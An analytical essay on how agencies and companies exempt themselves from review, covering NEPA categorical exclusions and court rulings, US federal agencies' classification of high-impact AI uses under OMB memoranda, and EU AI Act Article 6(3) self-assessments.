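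Under the FAA's rules, an action likely to be highly controversial on environmental grounds could be an extraordinary circumstance. In *City of Phoenix v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had no good reason to expect the new Phoenix flight routes to be uncontroversial. The FAA had discussed them with airport staff but not with residents or senior city officials, so the lack of earlier objections was weak evidence that the public accepted them. The court cancelled the routes. In 2018, under an agreement with the city and neighbourhood groups, the FAA moved westbound departures back close to their old paths.

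That was a real correction, but it came more than three years after the flight paths changed. The city was also nearly barred from suing because it filed about six months after a 60-day deadline. The judges excused the delay, over one dissent, because the FAA had kept assuring the city that it was looking for a fix. The city won partly because of a safeguard in the FAA's own procedures, and an agency can drop such a safeguard when it rewrites its procedures.

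*Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024) concerned sightseeing flights over four national park sites near San Francisco. The FAA and the National Park Service adopted a plan that allowed about 2,500 flights a year, roughly the number already flying, and used an exclusion because they said the plan would add almost no harm. But the companies had been flying under interim permission, which Congress meant to last only until the agencies had studied the flights and written a plan. The D.C. Circuit rejected the exclusion because comparing the plan with those flights would have left them unstudied.

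Two of the three judges also said that CEQ had never had the power to issue binding regulations. That conclusion drew far more attention than the flights did, although most of the court's judges later called it unnecessary to the decision. The plan stayed in force. According to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, one judge wrote that cancelling it at once would have left the groups that won the case worse off than if they had never sued.

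### What *Seven County* changed

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate, mainly because the board had not properly analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion for a five-justice majority.

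Under that opinion, judges must defer to an agency's choices about how widely and how deeply to study a project, as long as those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A court should not cancel an approval because of a flaw in the impact statement unless the agency might have refused the project after a better study.

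The Supreme Court's ruling did not concern exclusions, but lower courts are extending its deference beyond impact statements. *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court’s NEPA Course Correction* (Babst, 2025) describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that applied the same deference to an environmental assessment, and quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". It is less clear how much deference courts owe an agency that has not studied an action. The Court reasoned that agencies know best how to conduct a study, which gives less support to an agency that conducted none. But if judges apply the rule on flawed impact statements to exclusions, challengers would be at a serious disadvantage, because they would have to show that a study nobody wrote might have changed the agency's decision.

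### What the win rates count

Danko and colleagues, three environmental lawyers writing for the National Association of Environmental Professionals, report that agencies succeeded in 92% of 13 appellate cases decided after *Seven County*. They list ten clear wins and one mixed result. They exclude another case from the statistics because the majority never discussed NEPA, and they give no result for the last, *Friends of the Everglades*. They seem to have reached 92% by counting that case as a win, which makes 11 wins in 12 cases. But the court in *Friends of the Everglades* had only suspended an injunction against an immigration detention centre, in a dispute that depended on whether the project was federal enough for NEPA to apply.

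On the same count, agencies won 11 of the 19 cases decided earlier in 2025. If *Seven County* had made no difference, a jump that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty. That is decent but not conclusive evidence that the decision influenced judges, because the mix of cases also changed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which won all eight of its cases that year, was the defendant in four of the 12 later cases and four of the 19 earlier ones.

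The year's results look different when sorted by the document in dispute:

| Document in dispute, 2025 | Decisions | Agency won | Mixed | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental assessment | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Environmental impact statement | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| No document, or a dispute over whether the action was federal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the year's totals. The ten wins for impact statements are based on the percentages that Danko and colleagues give. They also give the number as "12", but that cannot be right if two of the 12 had mixed results.

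The agencies' perfect record on exclusions since *Seven County* is almost no evidence of how appeals courts treat a challenged exclusion, because it consists of two wins and only one was about whether an exclusion applied. The first is the 2025 ruling on the remedy in *Marin Audubon*, a case in which the agencies had already lost on the exclusion itself. The second is *Center for a Sustainable Coast v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, a dispute over a dock on the Georgia coast. The challengers argued that the project was too big for the Corps' exclusion. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, replied that the rule allows the shorter review where the Corps determines that a project is minor. A limit of that kind restrains an agency only as far as the agency's own judgement does.

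Cases over assessments are more informative, because an agency that stops at an assessment has usually excused itself from the full study. Agencies won 60% of those cases outright, compared with 83% of the cases over impact statements. In one of the losses, decided before *Seven County*, the Department of Transportation had skipped the full study for a rule on transporting liquefied natural gas, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had not looked hard enough at public safety. *Hoffman* and *O'Reilly* were earlier losses of the same general kind. There are few cases, but they fit the idea that agencies have less evidence to show a judge when they have studied less.

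### A data centre approved on a solar plant's assessment

In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) assessed a small solar plant with batteries on public land near Boulder City, Nevada, and found no significant impact. The developer did not build it, and in November 2025 asked to put a data centre on the site instead. On 26 June 2026 BLM agreed without writing a new assessment or asking for public comment. It was the first data centre that BLM had approved on its land. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* presents the approval as part of a federal effort, under an executive order, to speed up permits for data centres.

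BLM used a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a checklist by which it finds that an existing study already covers a new action. Unlike an exclusion, this relies on a real study of a particular site, and it makes sense if, say, a developer switches to a different make of solar panel. For Townsite, BLM reasoned that the two projects were essentially alike. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), which presents the case of that environmental group and the Sierra Club, lists BLM's grounds: the same parent company, location, roads and connections to outside infrastructure, and the fact that both were "industrial uses". Those grounds mostly describe the applicant and the site, with little about what the buildings would do.

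| | Solar plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces up to 19 megawatts | Needs 167 megawatts |
| Batteries | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | 560 acre-feet (challengers' figure) |
| Water in use, per year | 2 to 3 acre-feet | About 2.2 acre-feet |

An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. The 560 acre-foot figure is based on builders using 500,000 gallons every day for a year. That is probably too high, but a tenth of it would still be more than double the solar plant's total. BLM had a point about water use during operation, because 2,000 gallons a day falls within the old estimate. However, that daily figure excludes a single fill of the cooling system with up to 400,000 gallons of water and antifreeze, or about 1.2 acre-feet.

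The two groups and Boulder City appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in BLM's parent department. On 1 September the board suspended the approval until it decides the appeals. BLM had based the exemption on a study of a different kind of project. According to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*, Judge David Gunter called the projects "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment" and noted that no BLM document had ever analysed the harms of a data centre.

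The law firm Beatty Wozniak, which serves energy companies, notes a smaller point in *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026). BLM had described both construction periods as "12 to 18 months", which the board said hid a 50% increase. The developer's promises, such as meeting standards for dark night skies, helped its record but could not replace an assessment. The board considered the national priority on AI infrastructure but still applied its usual NEPA standard.

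BLM had overreached in a similar way before. It had issued an adequacy determination that relied on an old oil and gas study to cover unconventional gas extraction, which had greater and different effects. The same board rejected that determination, and in 2004 the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for several Rocky Mountain states, upheld the board's decision.

The board acted within ten weeks and before construction began, whereas the jets had been flying over Phoenix for years when the D.C. Circuit ruled. But the stay is provisional. It rests on a finding that the challengers are likely to win, and KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as disputed on 2 December. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that BLM could simply supplement the old assessment,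 take comments and go ahead. The developer has promised a comprehensive environmental review. It also told the board that it might come under pressure to abandon the project if a stay were granted, so the delay may affect the project more than the review does.

### Faribault

Minnesota has its own environmental review law, under which a city often decides whether a private project needs a full environmental impact statement. In August 2025 the city of Faribault approved a short assessment of a data centre of up to 500,000 square feet and decided that the project did not need an impact statement. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a non-profit, appealed, alleging major omissions in the assessment. The state's Court of Appeals reversed the city's decision on 8 June 2026.

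An article in Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026) gives the court's three objections. The city had too little evidence on air quality and noise, it had not explained its estimate of greenhouse gas emissions, and nothing in its file showed that it had considered combined effects with other projects. On the second point, MPR News' *Appeals court rules against Faribault* (2026) reports that the final assessment put emissions 98% lower than the draft had, without giving a reason. A correction of that size could be honest, but an outsider cannot tell without seeing the calculation.

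The city said that it had acted in good faith on the information it had, and the developer said that the design was still at an early stage. Many threshold decisions are made under these conditions, which is why an early finding of "no significant effect" deserves suspicion. The court refused to let the city leave the missing analysis to later permits. Approvals for the Macondo well went ahead without a detailed study of a blowout because that analysis was deferred in the same way. The court told the city to order a full study or to postpone its decision for up to 30 days while it collected the information. Faribault could therefore still find "no significant effect" after collecting more information.

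The same group sued over a Google data centre in Pine Island, also in Minnesota, and a judge halted construction. The settlement requires a new assessment supervised by the state's pollution agency, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The challengers therefore secured a different supervisor, whereas most of the court rulings sent the question back to the body that had got it wrong.

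### Whether lawsuits made reviews slow

Critics of NEPA litigation think it has done more harm than the exemptions. Kavanaugh wrote that a modest 1970 law had grown into a "judicial oak" that hindered the building of infrastructure. In the critics' view, judges faulted agencies for what they had left out, so agencies studied more and wrote longer documents to be safe. Those documents took years and gave the next challenger more to attack. The Utah railway is a good example, because the D.C. Circuit found even a 3,600-page review inadequate. Critics add that opponents could stop a project despite losing in court, because the developer might run out of money before the ruling.

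*The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) traces the argument's recent popularity to the "abundance" movement, which holds that rules from the 1970s now block housing and clean energy. Xuereb accepts that the shortages are real but argues that weakening NEPA shifts the burdens of development onto other people. One example is the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, which helped lead to NEPA. Federal officials had let Union Oil drill with 239 feet of protective steel casing instead of the required 300. Residents had objected to drilling for years, but no law made the government answer them. The example shows that an unexamined waiver can do harm, but not that lawsuits over paperwork would have prevented the spill.

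Federal appeals courts issued about 23 NEPA decisions a year from 2006 to 2024, so few projects waited for one, but fear of a lawsuit could also slow reviews that nobody challenges. Some of that fear seems rational, because agencies often lose at least part of a case over a short assessment. If fear was the main cause of long reviews, those begun after *Seven County* should be shorter. But Congress set page limits and deadlines in 2023 and CEQ rescinded its regulations in 2025, so it will be hard to tell which change shortened them. A better test would compare similar projects at agencies that opponents often sue and agencies that they rarely sue.

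The complaint about slow reviews is weaker for exclusions, because a typical one takes days or weeks. Litigation may have had a less visible effect, which was to discourage agencies from creating new exclusions. After *Bosworth*, an agency that wanted one had reason to expect a lawsuit over the evidence for it, and it was easier to keep writing assessments for work that was nearly always harmless. This may partly explain why agencies let their exclusions stagnate, as the Institute for Progress found.

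### How many exemptions a judge ever sees

Agencies use exclusions roughly 100,000 times a year, and in 2025 federal appeals courts examined only one of those uses. CEQ's rough estimates of the share of reviews of each type imply at most about 5,000 assessments and 1,000 impact statements a year, so appeals courts decided at least one case for every 350 assessments and one for every 90 statements. These ratios are approximate because the decisions mostly concern actions from earlier years, but both are far higher than one in 100,000.

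Danko and colleagues did not review trial courts, where most NEPA cases start and many end. Even if trial judges had decided 100 exclusion cases that year, that would be one use in 1,000. Most of the rest, such as repainting offices, need no judge. The rate that matters is the share of wrong exemptions that reach court, and nobody knows how many exemptions are wrong. If 5% of uses were wrong, there would be 5,000 a year, and 100 lawsuits aimed only at those would reach 2% of them. In the simple model, a 2% chance of being caught seldom makes a study worth its cost to a self-interested agency. Agencies also win many cases, which would weaken the deterrent further.

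A project like Townsite is much more likely to be challenged. It was the first of its kind, it stood near an organised town with its own lawyers, and national groups were watching for it, so a lawsuit was close to certain. Courts and appeal boards can therefore discipline exemptions for large, visible projects, but they review far too few ordinary exclusions to have much effect on them.

Rulings influence people who were never in court. Two days after the Townsite stay, Beatty Wozniak advised developers to pay for thorough analysis and consult local governments early. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026) predicts that other data centres proposed on public land in Nevada will now get rigorous review. This is an advocate's forecast, but BLM would be taking an obvious risk if it reused another solar study. Rulings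 probably have the least influence where an agency expects no one to notice an exemption. They can also work against stricter review, as when the court in *Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar* struck down BLM's attempt to tighten its drilling exclusions.

A successful challenge to an exclusion would affect thousands of uses, but the Supreme Court has made such challenges harder to bring. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged Forest Service rules that exempted small fire and timber projects from public notice, comment and appeal. The groups had settled their dispute over the only project they could show would affect one of their members, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not challenge the rules without such a project. Challengers therefore usually have to find a project that used the exclusion and affects them personally, but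 many agencies do not publish a record of when they use exclusions.

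## US federal agencies deciding which of their own AI is high-impact

Opponents of a categorical exclusion under NEPA often struggle to find a project they can sue over. When an agency exempts its own AI, the public can't sue over the exemption itself, because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules in memoranda that give the public no enforceable rights. People can still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination. Nearly every civilian agency must also publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and mark the high-impact ones, so outsiders can compare thousands of these decisions, which has rarely been possible under NEPA.

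The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued these rules in 2024, under President Biden, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced them with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

### The "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Examples include effects on someone's access to housing, credit or a job, on their health, or on critical infrastructure. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. M-25-21 also lists 15 kinds of use presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and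 detecting benefit fraud.

M-24-10 already applied the principal-basis test to its two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", but its list of presumed uses was broader than M-25-21's. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2024 labels covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. M-25-21 presumes a use to be high-impact only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official can therefore conclude that a use never triggered the presumption, and then nobody has to write down a reason.

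An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI. It has to test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the AI afterwards, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI must check the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the AI.

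M-24-10 also required agencies using rights-impacting AI to look for disparities between demographic groups, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 does not require notification, which makes classification errors harder to find, because someone who doesn't know that software helped reject their claim has no reason to ask how the agency classified it.

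### Ruling a use out, or waiving a practice

An agency can avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, by waiving a practice, or by running the use as a pilot. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who both promotes and oversees its use of AI. M-25-21 reduced that officer's role in deciding that uses are not high-impact, but kept the officer's role in granting waivers.

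| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rule out a presumed use | Only the Chief AI Officer | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| What they need | A documented risk assessment of that system in its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB on uses ruled out | Within 30 days, with evidence | On request |
| Yearly recertification of uses ruled out | Required | Not required |
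| Who may waive a practice | Only the Chief AI Officer | Only the Chief AI Officer |
| Pilots | Exempt only for testing, or for evaluating a product before buying it | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

M-25-21 is inconsistent about reporting. Its main text has agencies send OMB, on request, their decisions that a use is not high-impact, but a summary table at the end has them report these decisions directly. Both memoranda require agencies to publish a summary of each decision and waiver.

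The grounds for a waiver are the same in both. The Chief AI Officer must find, from a risk assessment of the specific system, that following a practice would increase risks overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

A manager who wants to avoid the practices for a use presumed to be high-impact will find it easier to have the use ruled not high-impact than to get a waiver. A waiver requires a risk assessment and the personal approval of a senior official, and it removes only the practices it names. Ruling that the use is not high-impact takes a written note from a less senior official and removes all seven practices. An agency that cared only about minimizing its own work would rarely use a waiver.

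OMB published a draft of the first memorandum in November 2023 and received 208 written comments. Some commenters objected that Chief AI Officers would have too much freedom to waive the practices, and proposed time limits, periodic reviews, publication of waivers or no waivers at all. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had added yearly certification and public summaries. M-25-21 later kept the yearly certification for waivers but dropped it for decisions that a use is not high-impact.

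OMB also rejected some commenters' request for an exhaustive list of risky uses, which would have left agencies less to interpret. It answered that risk depends heavily on context and that no list could cover everything the government does. It also declined to commit in advance to tying agencies' budgets to compliance. Other commenters feared that an agency could avoid the rules by citing a trivial national security purpose, since both memoranda exclude national security systems. OMB replied that the executive order behind the memorandum required this exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

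### Whether agencies now label fewer uses as risky

The 2024 figures come in two versions. On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 37 agencies and 1,757 uses, of which 227 (13%) carried a risk label. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the credit union regulator. The total rose to 2,133 uses, of which 351 (16.5%) were labelled. All 124 additional labelled uses came from Justice.

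For 2025, agencies reported 3,611 uses and labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. That share is clearly lower than in the complete January count, but almost the same as in the December count. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% increase in uses, measured from the December count, but the increase from the complete count is 69%.

The table below compares OMB's January count with AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's 2025 file.

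| Agency | Labelled risky, 2024 | Labelled high-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1.5%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |
| All others | 41 of 1,113 (4%) | 29 of 1,480 (2%) |
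| Total | 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) | 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) |

About half of the fall comes from faster growth in the AI inventories of agencies with few risky uses, not from how agencies apply the label. If every row had kept its 2024 share, the 2025 total would still have fallen to about 14.2%. NASA's inventory grew the most. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to listing research projects that the agency had previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a report by the federal technology news site FedScoop.

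The rest of the fall, about 68 uses, comes from agencies labelling a smaller share of their AI uses high-impact than before. The Justice Department contributed the most, with 114 high-impact uses in 2025 instead of the roughly 162 it would have had at its 2024 share. This doesn't show that Justice relabelled anything, since its new uses may have been less risky.

Following the same uses from one year to the next is a better test, and Brookings did this by matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that had a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained a label for the first time. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

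Losing 15% of labels in a year is a lot if agencies were wrong to remove each one, but they may instead have been correcting labels they had applied too freely under the broader 2024 presumption. The comparison also covers only 207 of the 351 uses labelled in 2024, because agencies had renamed or dropped the others or the public file lacked the identifiers needed to follow them.

The 2025 inventory also has a new category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. It contains 110 uses, about one for every four labeled high-impact. FedScoop reports that many agencies again said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a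 principal basis. She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

### Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more AI uses than any other agency and labelled two of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215. Some of that gap makes sense, since Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and HHS mostly funds, regulates and researches health care. But Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at HHS, and HHS apparently considered none of them high-impact. The two uses it labelled both concern identity checks, one of adults who want to care for unaccompanied migrant children and one for deciding eligibility for benefits.

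None of the four AI uses that HHS labelled in 2024 appears as high-impact in 2025. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* traces what happened to each. One is a system from the software company Palantir that the Office of Refugee Resettlement uses for children separated from their parents at the border. Border officials send information about the parents as free text, and the AI extracts the key facts and checks whether anything is missing. HHS presumed this use to be high-impact but decided it was not, on the grounds that the tool was "narrowly focused" on extracting data and its outputs were not a principal basis for a decision.

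That reading of the definition is defensible, and the tool may well improve on the office's earlier tracking, which was manual and inconsistent. But if the AI misreads a parent's details, staff could make a wrong decision even though the AI itself decides nothing. M-25-21 mentions this kind of risk in a separate section on AI that "merely informs" a decision, but those uses meet its definition of high-impact only if the output is also a principal basis for the decision.

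Another of the four helped with reports about the safety of children whom the office had released. In 2024 the AI was to recommend which reports staff should handle first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory, under a different name, covers extracting data and checking that forms are complete but doesn't mention priorities. If HHS really removed the ranking, the tool became less risky, and its label should arguably change too. But the office is short of staff and receives hundreds of these reports a day, and people are most likely to rely on whatever the software extracts under those conditions.

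The other two were tools for reviewing applications to health workforce programmes. One would have generative AI read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS neither labelled these tools high-impact nor listed them as presumed high-impact but ruled out, although M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI covers effects on access to education and employment. Both were still in development, so HHS has time to revisit this. Because neither tool was listed, the 110 recorded decisions can't include every borderline case.

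Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that the published reasons are two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. Agencies also label tools differently in ways that risk doesn't easily explain. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information from documents. That seems less dangerous than a tool that handles records of separated families.

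### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. M-24-10 had set an earlier deadline of 1 December 2024, but *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), from the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports that OMB gave 206 uses an extra year. Before that year was up, M-25-21 moved the deadline to April 2026. Uses with extensions could therefore run for about two years after M-24-10 without all of its safeguards. OMB had to approve each extension, so agencies did not grant these themselves.

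FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and compared their inventories for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Energy | Removed the label from its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records management system |
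| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, and filled in the safeguard fields for 90 others |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and listed no appeal process for the other two high-impact uses |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Justice, Homeland Security, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update |

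The missing updates may matter more than the changed labels. Homeland Security agents use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identity. The department labels the app high-impact, but the public could not see whether the safeguards were in place by the deadline. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay.

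There were almost no waivers. The previous autumn, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agencies' compliance plans and found that nearly all described a waiver process but none reported granting a waiver. In April, FedScoop described a waiver for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review, but it also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool needed neither the review nor the waiver.

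Agencies issued few waivers and ruled out many more uses as not high-impact, which fits with waivers being the more burdensome route. The scarcity of waivers could also mean that most agencies found the practices manageable, or that some neither followed the practices nor waived them. Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach.

The combined figures have changed little since then. Government Executive dates OMB's last update to 14 April, and AI Analytics still counted 445 high-impact uses when it rebuilt its register from OMB's file on 20 August. Agencies can revise their own lists separately, and EPA's *AI Use Case Inventory* page offers a spreadsheet dated 4 May.

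### What a reader of the inventory can tell

Energy may have been right to remove the high-impact label from Copilot. Staff mostly use a general office assistant to draft, summarise and search, and decisions about people's rights need not depend on that work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) treats these as routine tasks that agencies may report together, unless a particular use is high-impact. If so, Energy's mistake was applying the label.

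OMB defines a use as a specific scenario, and staff can use Copilot in many scenarios. If a manager at Oak Ridge asked it to rank job applicants, that use would count as federal hiring, which M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, however the inventory labels Copilot in general. A single label for the product would be accurate only if the laboratory stopped staff from using it that way. The inventory entry does not show whether it does, and the Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop.

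The timing of the changes is also ambiguous. The label required little of an agency before April and seven practices afterwards, so an agency that wanted to avoid work would drop labels just before the deadline. A conscientious agency might drop some then too, because the deadline would prompt its first careful review. Checking how far each use had got with its safeguards could help separate these explanations. Avoidance would be more likely if agencies mostly dropped the label from uses with unfinished safeguards, while dropping it just as often from uses that already complied would look more like honest correction.

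Some of the evidence suggests that agencies were not deliberately avoiding the rules. EPA kept the label on its one deployed high-impact use, which picks hazardous waste sites for inspection, even though it had not met all the requirements. An agency trying to hide a breach would have reclassified that use first. Moving a tool back to pre-deployment, as Veterans Affairs did, is what M-25-21 requires of an agency that can't comply, provided staff stop using the tool. The inventory records the new status but doesn't show whether use has stopped.

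The inventory also relies on people inside the agency to report AI uses. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a checklist for identifying high-impact uses and a working group that reviews them, but the process starts with self-reporting. Energy's information office asks for the same checklist when it reviews AI purchases, which may catch some unreported uses. Tools that staff build themselves or get free would be easier to miss.

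EPA's list shows how much the "principal basis" test leaves to judgement. According to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), one regional office is piloting generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. EPA says the AI's output is not the principal basis for its decisions. That is probably true if staff check the summaries against the comments, but much less likely if they read only the summaries. EPA's list entry could be worded the same way in either case.

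Even when an agency correctly labels a use high-impact, it may not have assessed it. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. For any given safeguard, about 71% of high-impact uses in AI Analytics' register have no entry, but that figure includes tools still in development, which don't have to report, and a blank doesn't necessarily mean that nothing was done. Of the 128 high-impact uses with an answer about appeals, 16 had an appeal process in place, 78 were still setting one up, and agencies marked the other 34 as not applicable.

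The best place to look for wrong exemptions is the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. One outside reviewer could examine all of them in about a year, at two working days each. That review would miss uses that agencies never listed as presumed high-impact, such as the scholarship scoring tool. To find those, a reviewer would have to sample the roughly 3,000 uses that have no risk label.

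## Companies deciding that AI laws do not cover their systems

US federal agencies must list even the AI uses they consider harmless, but private companies mostly don't have to. When a company decides that an AI law doesn't cover its product, outsiders may never learn that it made that decision. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. A supplier that concludes its system is not "high-risk" avoids duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but it will have to register that conclusion.

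### The four conditions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system treat it as not high-risk if the system is meant to do any one of these:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data;
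2. improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as oddities in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this list. A system is exempt if it meets any one of the conditions, and its provider judges whether it does. Nobody separately checks whether the system could do harm. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain and says the conditions should therefore be read narrowly.

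The exemption works much like a categorical exclusion under NEPA, because it uses the type of task as a proxy for the level of risk. Its nearest equivalent to the check for extraordinary circumstances is the rule that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might fit the third condition, but if it also rates the recruiters, it profiles them and the provider can't use the exemption.

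The European Commission also writes that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. US agencies have had more discretion, since they could drop a risk label by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment before it sells the system. The document should explain what the system is for, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can ask for it at any time. Under Article 80 they can also check the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines mention fines for providers that misclassified a system in order to get around those rules. A provider with a plausible excuse may therefore have to do little more than the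 work it skipped, which is mostly what happens to an agency that loses a NEPA case.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Annex III lists software that analyses and filters job applications. Suppose the first version of a company's recruitment tool reads each CV, puts degrees and past jobs into fixed fields, and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission gives an almost identical system as an example of an exempt one. It calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. This may be a mistake, though the two conditions overlap.

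A year later the company adds a score from 1 to 100 for how well each applicant fits the job. The tool loses its exemption because it now judges applicants instead of only reformatting what they wrote. It is very probably profiling them too. It loses the exemption even if recruiters can ignore the score, because the Commission considers a system to be evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by drawing up a shortlist.

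The company might then try to sell the score as a separate product and keep the exemption for the database. But the draft guidelines treat components that work together towards a listed use as one system, so the database would also be high-risk if it fed the score. A component stays eligible for exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs don't materially influence the examination of an individual case.

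Search is harder to classify. Another of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that produces a shortlist of matching profiles when recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a list of matching people. The difference seems to be how much the software determines what counts as a match, so a provider could make an exempt database high-risk with a routine update that sorts results by relevance. If nobody at the company reopened the assessment, this would be exemption creep.

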